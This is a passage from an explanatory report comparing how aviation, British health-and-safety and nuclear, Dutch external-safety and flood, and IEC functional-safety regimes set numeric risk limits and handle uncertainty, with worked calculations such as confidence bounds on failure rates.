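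The manufacturer proposes the data, the assumptions and the margin, and the certifying authority decides whether the justification is convincing. The FAA encourages manufacturers to seek its agreement on their approach early. This flexibility is understandable because one rule covers everything from door latches to flight computers. But it means an outsider who reads "1 in a billion" cannot tell how cautious the estimate is.

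After a battery fire on a Boeing 787, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA give its certification engineers written guidance and training, so that manufacturers using new technology would have to fully identify and justify their assumptions. It also asked for an appropriate level of conservatism. The FAA cites its 2024 circular as its response, but the circular has no standard for how much conservatism is enough.

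### Single failures

The calculation alone is rarely enough for certification. The FAA treats meeting the numeric target as some evidence of compliance, but not if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. It also has rules that apply regardless of the calculated probability.

The oldest requirement is that no single failure may be catastrophic. A manufacturer must assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive the failure. This makes statistical sense because nobody can test a part for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can, however, measure rates of a few failures per million hours for two separate parts and multiply them.

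As a narrow exception, a manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue this. When the FAA wrote a related rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to leave out single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. The FAA, supported by Boeing, kept them in on the grounds that excluding them would reduce safety.

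Multiplying two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in a thousand failures of the main actuator also disabled the standby, that would add 4 in a billion per flight hour, four times the original result. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Engineers have to look for shared causes, such as a burst tyre that damages two systems, cables that run through the same space, or a maintenance error repeated on both units.

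### Design errors

A worn part fails more or less at random, but a design error can affect every aircraft of the type whenever the same circumstances arise. Engineers can find such errors in simple systems by testing exhaustively, but they can't do this for complex systems, either because they can't identify every state the system might enter or because there are too many to test.

Manufacturers can instead use development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. They check that the requirements are complete and correct, and then that the finished system meets them. The more severe the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software, the FAA recognises the industry standard DO-178.

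Development assurance doesn't produce a probability that an error remains, so the one-in-a-billion calculation leaves out such errors. This is more honest than inventing a failure rate for software, but the calculated figure therefore covers only part of the risk, and the authority has to judge the rest from the quality of the development work.

### Limits on hidden failures

A fleet average can hide a few flights with much higher risk. In the actuator example, most aircraft have a working standby. If an aircraft's standby has failed unnoticed, only the main actuator prevents a catastrophe, and the risk is 4 in a million per flight hour. That is 4,000 times the target, even though the fleet average meets it.

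Working groups of regulators and manufacturers spent years on this problem, which they called "specific risk", before EASA adopted new limits in 2020 and the FAA followed in 2024. The FAA said that weak standards for hidden failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents. Its earlier rules had allowed it to certify aircraft in which a hidden failure and just one more failure could cause a catastrophe.

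The limits apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. If the hidden failure has already happened, the remaining risk must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure must also have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The actuators meet both numerical limits, at 4 in a million per flight hour and 1 in 2,000.

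The FAA's circular gives an example of a system that meets the averaged target but exceeds both limits. Seven combinations of failures in the system would each be catastrophic, and their combined probability is about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour. One hidden failure occurs 4 times per million hours, and mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. In another combination, the remaining risk once the hidden failure is present is 2 in 100,000 per flight hour, twice the limit.

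The FAA originally proposed a 1 in 1,000 limit for every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if three or four further failures were needed to cause harm. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

The hidden-failure limits have no confidence level either. However, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are far easier to check against service records than 1 in a billion, so an error in them is more likely to be found.

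### A wrong assumption about pilots

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognise a failure and the response isn't too demanding, an analyst may assume they will respond correctly.

Boeing made an assumption of this kind about the 737 MAX. A flight-control function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted activation and counter it with an existing procedure, so it classed such an activation as a major failure condition in normal flight. False sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. The crews, who faced several alerts at once, lost control, and 346 people died.

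Because the condition was classed as major, its target was 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Requiring even 99% confidence in the sensor's failure rate would not have exposed the mistake, because the mistake was about what would happen after the sensor failed.

In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 circular implements that instruction. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists about whether a crew would recognise a failure and act in time, and may need to confirm the answer in a simulator. They should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all.

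## British tolerability limits: cautious estimates and the duty to reduce risk

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires almost every employer in Britain to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". By contrast, the FAA certifies an aircraft that meets its rules without asking whether the manufacturer could have made it safer at reasonable cost. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main body enforcing the Act, later added numeric limits to guide its own decisions.

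### From a nuclear inquiry to a general framework

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor, Sizewell B. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE did so in 1988, and revised the document after public comment and a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point.

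The revised version, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to fall further if possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE wrote that experts alone should not make the final judgement, because other people have to bear the risk.

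HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this approach to workplace hazards in general. It has three regions, with these guideline figures for an individual's risk of death:

| Region | Risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, except in unusual circumstances |
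| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, although the legal duty still applies |

HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". It set them with the most hazardous activities in mind, and the risks in most industries are far lower. Even in farming, forestry and related work, about 1 worker in 13,000 died in an accident in 1999/2000. Public concern also tends to force action before the risk to any one person gets near the limit.

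HSE proposed a separate limit for disasters. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based this limit on the industrial complex at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

None of these limits has a confidence level, and HSE doesn't specify whether to compare them with a mean, a median or a high percentile. It handles uncertainty mainly through the assumptions behind the estimate and through the duty to keep reducing risk.

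### Precaution where knowledge is poor

HSE treats ignorance, where nobody has thought of a relevant hazard, separately from uncertainty about identified hazards. To address ignorance, it consults widely and exposes its thinking to criticism early. For uncertainty, an appendix to the 2001 document describes a procedure that depends on what is uncertain.

If analysts understand both the likelihood and the consequences of an accident reasonably well, they do a conventional risk assessment and test how far the result depends on their assumptions. If the likelihood is very uncertain, they assume that the accident will happen and consider only its consequences. If the consequences are very uncertain, they assume what those consequences would be. For example, a regulator might assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it strictly. The assumed scenario can range from the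 most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and gets more severe as uncertainty grows.

Unlike a rule based on percentiles, this procedure still works when analysts have almost no idea how likely an accident is. They can't say where the 95th percentile lies, but they can still consider the accident's consequences. However, HSE gives no numerical rule for when the evidence is too poor for a conventional assessment, so two inspectors could treat the same hazard differently.

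HSE is also cautious in choosing whose risk to calculate. It usually uses a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. Near a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house, or someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most likely to be contaminated. Neighbours can then compare their own lives with the assumed one. The method also prevents an employer from reducing each worker's calculated risk by rotating more people through a dangerous job without making the job any safer.

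A formula from the Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, shows how much such an assumption can matter. For each accident that could expose a worker to radiation,

yearly risk of death = dose × 0.05 × yearly frequency of the accident.

The dose is in sieverts, and 0.05 is the chance of death per sievert. Suppose that a building has one serious accident scenario, with a dose of 0.2 sieverts and a frequency of 4 in 10,000 per year. The risk is then

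0.2 × 0.05 × 4 in 10,000 = 4 in a million per year,

which is above HSE's broadly acceptable level. But the formula assumes that the worker is in the building whenever the accident happens. Keeping one post staffed around the clock typically takes five shift workers, so each is there about a fifth of the time. This reduces the risk to 0.8 in a million, below the line. The formula also gives everyone the dose of the most exposed worker. If a typical worker would receive half as much, the risk is 0.4 in a million.

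Readers can't tell from the figure of 4 in a million alone that it contains a tenfold margin. The margin isn't pure exaggeration, because five people share the post, and if each of them would receive the full dose, the chance that the accident kills one of them is still about 4 in a million per year.

### Cautious best estimates in planning advice

HSE also advises local authorities on whether to allow new buildings near chemical plants, fuel stores and major pipelines. Authorities must consult HSE about certain developments within a "consultation distance" that HSE sets around each site. For most housing, HSE "advises against" permission if the yearly risk is above 10 in a million, and does not if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, it looks more closely at the size of the development and the people who would live there. It applies different criteria to schools, hospitals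 and old people's homes.

These figures are much stricter than the 1 in 10,000 limit for existing risks to the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

HSE calls the estimates behind this advice "cautious best estimates". Analysts use realistic values where they have the evidence to justify them, and lean towards overstating the risk where they don't. The term does not correspond to any percentile. How cautious the result is depends on how many inputs lack good evidence and how far the analyst leans towards caution on each of them.

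Part of the caution comes from how harm is defined. Harper's *Pipelines Risk Assessment in the HSE* gives the planning figures as chances of receiving a "dangerous dose", meaning enough heat, blast or toxic gas to injure people seriously and kill some of the most vulnerable. Most healthy people would survive it, so a limit of 1 in a million on a dangerous dose is stricter than the same limit on death. HSE's 2001 document blurs this distinction by using the risk of a dangerous dose in one paragraph and the risk of death in the next.

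A single input can make a risk estimate cautious. In its pipeline risk calculations, HSE included a failure at Palaceknowe in Scotland that resulted from ground movement, probably caused by people. UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, suggested basing the rate for such failures on the thickness of the pipe wall. In its *Response to UKOPA Concerning their Issue paper*, HSE rejected this as unrealistic for unforeseen events and said that no data would support it. HSE's position seems right, because if a category contains only one recorded failure, leaving it out reduces the observed rate to zero, and the next unforeseen event will probably have a different cause.

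For consistency, HSE gives its inspectors a standard set of failure rates. HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) states that these rates are intended only for planning cases. HSE did not originally intend inspectors to use them to assess a company's own safety report, because the rates may not account for factors that matter at a particular plant.

### How ALARP changes the role of confidence

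The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE expects employers to adopt established good practice first, whatever the estimated risk. Operators of some of the most hazardous installations, including offshore platforms, must justify their decisions in a written safety case.

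Under ALARP, an operator whose estimated risk is well below the limit must still consider what more it could do, and uncertainty affects how much it has to spend. If the limit were the only requirement, uncertainty would matter mainly when the estimate was close to it. HSE wants employers to favour safety when they compare costs with benefits, and how far they should do so depends partly on how much precaution the circumstances warrant.

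Suppose a measure would reduce the yearly risk of death for 100 neighbours of a plant from 90 to 40 in a million, and would last 40 years. It would prevent

100 × 50 in a million × 40 = 0.2 deaths on average.

Suppose a £1 million safety measure is expected to prevent 0.2 deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is worth about £200,000 without discounting. If costs and benefits had equal weight, the operator could refuse to pay for the measure. But if costs are grossly disproportionate only when they exceed benefits by a factor of 10, the operator must spend up to £2 million. If the true benefit were five times the estimate, the measure would be worth its cost even without this factor. The factor therefore favours safety when estimates are uncertain, without requiring anyone to choose a percentile.

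The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear regulation from HSE, uses a gross disproportion factor of 10 as its starting point for high risks, based on evidence to the Sizewell inquiry. But ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) has no formula for gross disproportion, and the courts have not given authoritative guidance on it. An operator therefore can't know in advance exactly how much it must spend.

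A multiplier also can't compensate for an accident missing from the model. A measure that protects only against that accident has a calculated benefit of zero, which remains zero after multiplication. The requirement to follow good practice covers some of this gap because it doesn't depend on the calculation.

### Realistic and conservative estimates in nuclear safety

Most of ONR's nine numerical targets have two figures. The Basic Safety Level is the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk, and the stricter Basic Safety Objective is the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk. For the risk that an accident kills a given person off the site, the Level is 100 in a million a year and the Objective is 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the Level is 10 in a million a year and the Objective is 0.1 in a million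 a year.

These targets are policy, except for some legal limits on radiation doses. If a facility exceeds a Level, ONR will consider shutting it down. ONR may let the operator continue if no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce the risk. This flexibility is hard to avoid because some facilities, such as radioactive waste stores, can't be shut down.

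ONR's choice between cautious and realistic estimates depends on the purpose of the analysis. According to ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), analysts should use them as follows:

| Analysis | Purpose | Estimate of radiation doses |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis analysis | Show that the plant can withstand foreseeable faults | Conservative |
| Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) | Estimate the risk from all the accidents in the model | Best estimate |
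| Severe accident analysis | Examine accidents beyond those the design must withstand | Best estimate |
| Comparison of safety measures | Decide what is reasonably practicable | Best estimate |

In design-basis analysis, the analyst assumes that a person off the site stays at the worst spot throughout a release, in the worst weather. The analyst counts emergency measures only if they are very likely to work, as a ban on contaminated food might be. The Level for the resulting dose is 1 millisievert if the initial fault occurs more than once in 1,000 years, rising to 100 millisieverts if it occurs less than once in 10,000 years. The Safety Directors Forum notes that even in this cautious analysis, ONR expects best estimates of how often initial faults occur, except for natural hazards such as earthquakes.

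In a PRA, by contrast, the analyst accounts for how often the wind blows towards the person when calculating the overall risk of death. ONR defines best-estimate data as reflecting the true frequency or probability, and allows some conservatism where uncertainty is high. This definition does not specify which kind of average to use. The Safety Directors Forum prefers the mean because it rises as uncertainty grows.

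Some of these estimates are very uncertain. For plutonium released by a fire at a reprocessing plant, ONR suggests that the 95th percentile of the amount released could be between 10 and 1,000 times the mean. The model of how the plutonium spreads through the air adds a further factor of 20. The Level and Objective for an individual's risk are only a factor of 100 apart, so such an estimate can't reliably show which region the plant is in. ONR therefore tells its inspectors that safety cases should not rely too heavily on absolute risk estimates without empirical support.

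### The dispute over stacked caution

The Safety Directors Forum argues that analysts often add far more caution than they realise when they combine cautious inputs. One nuclear operator found that its worst-case doses were about 200 times its best estimates. On review, it decided that the best estimates were cautious enough for design-basis analysis.

Such caution can be expensive. At one site, an overestimate of the radiation from fuel on a ramp led the operator to install an interlock to keep a door shut when radiation was high. When staff tested the interlock with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger it.

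Excessive caution can also make people less safe. Maintenance workers may receive radiation doses while testing equipment that protects against an accident whose risk has been exaggerated, and burdensome requirements can delay the dismantling of a dangerous building. If analysts overestimate the risk of one accident but not another, they may misjudge which risk is greater. Managers may cite the same unmeasured safety margin to excuse one problem after another, until they have used it up.

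The Forum recommends that analysts label every cautious or optimistic assumption. When they multiply several inputs to calculate a dose, they should typically set two at about the 95th percentile and use means for the rest. The guide bases this advice on an American bulletin, which found that a similar method gives a result close to the true 95th percentile. How close depends on the number of inputs and how uncertain each one is.

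Operators have an interest in this argument because they pay for safety measures, but their guide also gives examples of too little caution. In one, an analyst learned that a building had had two fires in ten years, argued that improvements would prevent any more, and assumed a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. An estimate based on the record would have been 1 in 5 per year, 2,000 times higher.

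Some of the Forum's advice could bias results. The Forum suggests looking hard for excessive caution to remove if a calculated dose is slightly above a threshold, but using the figure as it stands if the dose is slightly below. Analysts who look for excessive caution only when the dose is above the threshold will tend to underestimate doses overall. ONR tells its inspectors to make sure operators reduce doses through better protection rather than through "inappropriate refinement of the parameters" in the analysis.

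ONR nevertheless accepts much of the objection. In its 2024 framework, it warns that excessive caution about severe accidents can lead operators to conclude, wrongly, that no further improvement is practicable. For example, an analyst who assumes that the containment building always fails immediately will see no benefit in a filter that cleans gases released from it later. ONR recommends using best estimates for such decisions, and for weighing short-term against long-term risks when dismantling a plant.

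For most other uncertainties, ONR still expects conservative data and safety factors, backed by several independent arguments so that the safety case doesn't depend on any one of them. It also warns that a best estimate can miss a "cliff edge", where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences far worse. For example, a sea wall that works well against the expected tsunami may fail disastrously against a slightly higher one. ONR wants analysts to vary their assumptions to look for such effects.

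The two sides therefore agree on most of the principles but still have to settle how much caution a particular case needs. The Forum suggests calculating both a conservative figure and a best estimate, which would at least show the margin between them.

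## Dutch external safety: a legal limit with a prescribed calculation

Dutch law sets both the limit on risk to people living near hazardous sites and the method for calculating that risk. This leaves much less room than in Britain for operators and inspectors to argue about how cautious each estimate should be. Dutch officials call this field external safety because it concerns people outside the site fence.

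### Location-specific risk and group risk

The main limit applies to location-specific risk, the yearly chance that an accident would kill an unprotected person who stayed in one spot all year. Authorities may not allow homes or schools where this risk exceeds 1 in a million.

The explanatory notes to a draft decree, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), distinguish limit values from standard values. Authorities must observe a limit value but may depart from a standard value if they give reasons. The 1 in a million norm is a limit value for homes, schools and other vulnerable buildings, and a standard value for less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices. OFGV, a regional environment agency, advises that the reasons for departing from the standard value must be weighty.

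The limit applies to each activity separately. According to *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note by RIVM, the public health institute that maintains the calculation method, policy in the late 1980s also set a limit of 10 in a million for all activities together. Officials assumed that nobody would be exposed to more than ten sources, so they checked only the limit for each activity, and later legislation dropped the combined limit. Someone living among 15 activities could therefore legally face a total risk of 15 in a million. Aviation regulators similarly assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions.

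Group risk is the yearly chance that a single accident kills ten or more people. Dutch authorities have long compared it with an orientation value, which for industrial sites is

maximum yearly frequency of N or more deaths = 1 in 1,000 / N².

This gives 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred, and 1 in a billion for a thousand. Squaring N makes the formula much stricter about large accidents. If the allowed frequency fell only in proportion to N, a site could cause as many deaths per year on average through large accidents as through small ones.

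For 50 deaths, the orientation value is 1 in 2.5 million, 500 times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. HSE regards a site above its limit as unacceptable, but the Dutch orientation value has never been a legal limit. Dutch authorities had to weigh the group risk against the benefits of the activity, and could approve a plan that exceeded the value.

### Attention areas

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in January 2024, kept the limit on location-specific risk. For group risk, it introduced attention areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* by the national institute for public safety (NIPV). An attention area usually extends to the distance at which heat, blast or poison would reach a set level for a person inside a building. Authorities must still consider group risk when they allow buildings there,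 but they have no numeric limit to meet.

An accident's frequency has almost no effect on the size of these areas. RIVM sets the cut-off at 1 in 100 billion billion per year, which it calls arbitrary, so that every standard scenario counts. HSE does something similar when it assumes that an accident of very uncertain likelihood will happen and considers only the consequences. The areas aren't true worst cases, though. For explosions, the method assumes that a gas cloud ignites at the site boundary, because assuming ignition at the cloud's greatest extent would make the areas very large.

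The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat argues that the old group-risk curve was too abstract and came too late in planning. Planners can now consider measures that would not have changed the curve, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard. Some local policy still uses the orientation value. In February 2026, a municipal rule from the Rotterdam region (Gemeenteblad, 2026) used it to define raised group risk.

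### From a failure frequency to a line on a map

HSE gives its inspectors standard failure rates for planning advice, but Dutch law goes further and prescribes the method for everyone who makes the calculation. They must use the Safeti-NL software and follow a set of rules that fix the failure frequencies, ignition probabilities and accident scenarios. RIVM states that analysts may not substitute their own frequencies or use other software. Analysts make and justify their own choices only where the rules offer options or have gaps.

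For an ordinary storage tank, the rules reduce every possible accident to three: the tank bursts, its whole contents flow out in ten minutes, or they leak through a 10-millimetre hole. The analyst enters the site's layout and equipment and selects a weather station. The software then calculates how gas, heat and blast would spread over flat, empty ground. For each point on the map it adds up, over all the scenarios,

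frequency × chance that the effects reach the point × chance that they kill a person there.

The line joining the points where the total is 1 in a million is the risk contour.

At a filling station for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), the accident that determines the safety distance is a BLEVE, or boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion. The tank of a delivery lorry bursts and its contents can burn as a fireball. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) reports a study for the Hazardous Substances Council, a government advisory body, that tested how much the contour depends on the assumed probability of this accident. The study considered a station that handles 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year, supplied by lorries without heat insulation. With the prescribed probability, the contour was 50 metres from the filling point. A probability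 50% higher moved it to 100 metres, and one ten times higher moved it to 190 metres.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the contour can move so far. Suppose that a fireball has a frequency of 0.8 in a million per year and kills any unprotected person within 100 metres. A broken hose produces a jet of flame with a frequency of 4 in a million per year. The jet reaches 50 metres and points towards any given spot one time in ten. The risk within 50 metres is then

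0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 in a million per year.

Between 50 and 100 metres, only the fireball contributes to the risk, which is 0.8 in a million, so the contour lies at 50 metres. If the fireball's frequency rises by half, to 1.2 in a million, the contour moves out to 100 metres.

The contour is this sensitive because the method uses so few scenarios. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (2013) that the calculated risk may barely change over hundreds of metres. At the LPG station, a 50% error in one frequency, which is small for this field, would change whether a house 80 metres away is legal.

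### Why the government chose one method

A Dutch handbook had standardised much of the calculation by 1999, but in a 2001 comparison, consultancies using it still reached different results. In the explanatory text of its 2004 decree on external safety, the government said it was undesirable for a legal verdict to depend strongly on the choice of model or on expert judgement. The government chose one software package for the calculation in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008.

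European comparisons had found the same problem. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, an early exercise compared methods and data on an ammonia store. The later exercise, in which seven teams analysed another ammonia store, gives some idea of how far a common method can narrow the differences. After the teams made their first estimates, the organisers gave them all the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. For the ten-inch pipe, the ratio of the highest estimated frequency to the lowest fell from 20,000 to about 6.

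That is strong evidence for standardising inputs, but Lauridsen and colleagues found that estimates for one accident, a broken connection between a lorry and its unloading arm, still differed by a factor of 14,000. One team had included causes such as the lorry moving during unloading or a badly made connection, and had to guess their frequencies because it found no data. Without that team, the factor would have been 40. A prescribed frequency would have removed the disagreement, but it would not have shown whether the outlying team was too pessimistic or the others had missed something.

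The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank ruptured and spilled cold ammonia onto the water, their estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. They estimated group risk for an invented, unusually dense population near the store. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, compared with an orientation value of 10. All the teams therefore found that the site exceeded the orientation value, despite the hundredfold range in their estimates.

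### Equal treatment and its costs

Because the method is prescribed, two companies with identical installations get the same risk contour, and neither can shrink it by hiring a consultant who makes more optimistic assumptions. Uijt de Haag and colleagues of RIVM report that authorities and operators argue less than before. Inspectors can rerun the submitted files, and they sometimes find data that differ from the written report.

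The same evaluation reports that the quality of work done with the software varied widely. An analyst can describe a complex plant badly even when the method is fixed, and many users had little practice. By 2010 about 190 organisations held a licence, which required one employee to take a four-day course, but the country needed only about 250 assessments a year.

Fixed frequencies also make it hard to give a company credit for preventing accidents. A plant with excellent maintenance gets the same failure frequency for a pressure vessel as one with mediocre maintenance. The company can shrink its contour by storing less of a dangerous substance, but usually not by making a leak less likely. Under ALARP, by contrast, a British operator has to consider any reasonably practicable measure, even if a standard model doesn't account for its benefit.

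### Errors shared by every site

When analysts choose their own failure frequencies, some will probably choose figures that are too high and others too low. If the government prescribes a frequency that is ten times too low, every site that uses it will underestimate its risk, and comparing sites won't reveal the mistake.

The prescribed frequency for bursting pressure vessels shows how such an error could arise. Van Xanten and colleagues traced it to three studies published between 1969 and 1975, mainly of steam vessels. A Dutch study around 1980 then reduced the figure by a factor of at least ten without a thorough justification. The resulting probability of a BLEVE at a fixed installation was 40 to 140 times lower than the one British regulators used. Van Xanten and colleagues found no explanation for this difference, which is large enough to need one, though that doesn't prove the Dutch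 figure was wrong.

Other parts of the method were cautious. For a fireball from a 26.7-tonne lorry, the Dutch formula gave a chance of death above 50% out to 200 metres, HSE's formula out to 130 metres, and one from a standard textbook out to 70 metres. The method also assumes that the person is always outdoors, with no clothing to protect against heat. These choices may offset a low failure frequency, but nobody chose them for that purpose, and the balance will differ between types of accident.

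The Dutch rules don't set a confidence level for the final risk figure. When RIVM derives new failure frequencies for the calculation, it reports 50% and 95% confidence limits and uses the 95% limit when possible. But many older frequencies rest on data from the 1960s or on expert judgement. A site's total can therefore combine a 95% limit for one component with a central estimate for another, so it doesn't correspond to any particular percentile.

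Correcting a known error can be slow because a new risk estimate can make existing houses illegal or block planned ones. RIVM says this is why the ministry does not always prescribe new findings immediately. RIVM still publishes updated versions of the method and advises users to take them into account, so the legal estimate can differ from the best available one. Before version 9.2 of the software became compulsory in January 2025, RIVM commissioned a study of whether it would create planning problems, according to Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site.

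RIVM considers the method suitable for setting distances uniformly, but not for calculating exact conditions at a particular place in a built-up area. The contour is therefore more reliable as a consistent rule for dividing land than as an estimate of anyone's actual risk, though people may mistake a line drawn to the nearest metre for a precise measurement.

### Flood defences

Dutch flood-defence standards include epistemic uncertainty in the calculation. The law sets a yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike or dune, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. The aim is that by 2050 nobody behind these defences will face more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of dying in a flood. Standards are stricter where a flood would kill many people or cause great damage.

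Engineers have to estimate floods much rarer than once a century from only about a century of good river records, and they know the soil under a dike mainly from scattered borings. They assign probability distributions to the flood statistics, the soil strength and the errors in their models, then average over these distributions and over the chance variation in water levels from year to year. The result is a mean, like NASA's loss-of-crew figure, and has no separate confidence level.

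Suppose that a dike fails whenever the water rises above its crest, and that each extra 60 centimetres of water is ten times rarer. If the engineers' estimate of extreme water levels has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, averaging over that error multiplies the probability of failure by

exp[(ln 10 × 30/60)² / 2] ≈ 1.9.

This step would raise a dike's calculated probability from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 770, so the dike would miss a standard of 1 in 1,000. Better measurements reduce the error, so a water authority can sometimes meet the standard by investigating a dike instead of raising it. A chemical company has less reason to investigate its tanks, because what it learns won't change the prescribed failure frequencies.

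## Functional safety: confidence bounds on failure data

Engineers who design automatic protective systems may use their own failure data, unlike Dutch analysts, who must use the failure frequencies their government prescribes. But the engineers usually have to show a stated level of statistical confidence in their data.

Functional safety systems detect a dangerous condition and act on it. At a chemical plant, for example, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, and a controller closes a valve if the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, in 1998 and revised it in 2010. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), better known as IEC 61511, adapts it for chemical and other process industries.

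### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is a single protective task, such as closing that valve at high pressure. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level has a target failure measure, which is a range of permitted failure probabilities. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the ranges as follows:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
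|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, and the last column is for functions that it needs more often or continuously.

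Analysts choose a level by working backwards from the risk that the company or its regulator will tolerate. Suppose the pressure gets too high once a year, and the company will tolerate a ruptured vessel once in 200 years. The safety function may then fail no more than once in 200 times it is needed, which is in the SIL 2 range. This target covers one protective function, whereas the British and Dutch limits cover the risk to a person.

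The safety integrity level also determines how much redundancy the design needs and how carefully engineers must develop it, but the confidence levels apply only to the calculated failure probability.

### From a failure count to a confidence bound

Suppose valves of one type have failed dangerously twice in 10 million hours of use. The estimated rate is then 2.0 failures per 10 million hours, but chance has a large effect on such a small count. If the true rate were 3.6 per 10 million hours, about 30% of records of that length would still contain two failures or fewer.

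An upper confidence bound uses this reasoning. For n failures in T hours, the engineer looks for the failure rate λ at which a record with n or fewer failures would have a probability of only 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. If failures are independent and their rate is constant, the count follows a Poisson distribution, so the bound is the value of λ that solves

e^(−λT) × [1 + λT + (λT)²/2! + … + (λT)ⁿ/n!] = 1 − C.

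There is a shortcut. A record has at most n failures in T hours if failure number n + 1 comes after T. The time until that failure is the sum of n + 1 separate waits. Each wait, multiplied by 2λ, follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, a curve that statisticians have tabulated. The sum of the waits, multiplied in the same way, has 2n + 2 degrees of freedom. This gives

upper bound = χ² / 2T,

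where χ² is the value that a chi-square variable with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C.

Two failures give 6 degrees of freedom, for which χ² is 7.231 at 70% confidence and 10.645 at 90%. With T at ten million hours,

70% bound = 7.231 / 20 million = 3.6 per 10 million hours,

90% bound = 10.645 / 20 million = 5.3 per 10 million hours.

The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), an industry guide, applies the same method to two failures among four motors in five years. The estimate is 0.10 failures per motor-year and the 70% bound is 0.18. (The guide's general formula has 2n + 1 degrees of freedom, which is a slip, but its calculation uses the correct number.)

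The bound moves closer to the estimate as the record grows. All of the records below give the same estimate of 2.0 failures per 10 million hours:

| Record | 70% bound | 90% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 5 million hours | 4.9 | 7.8 |
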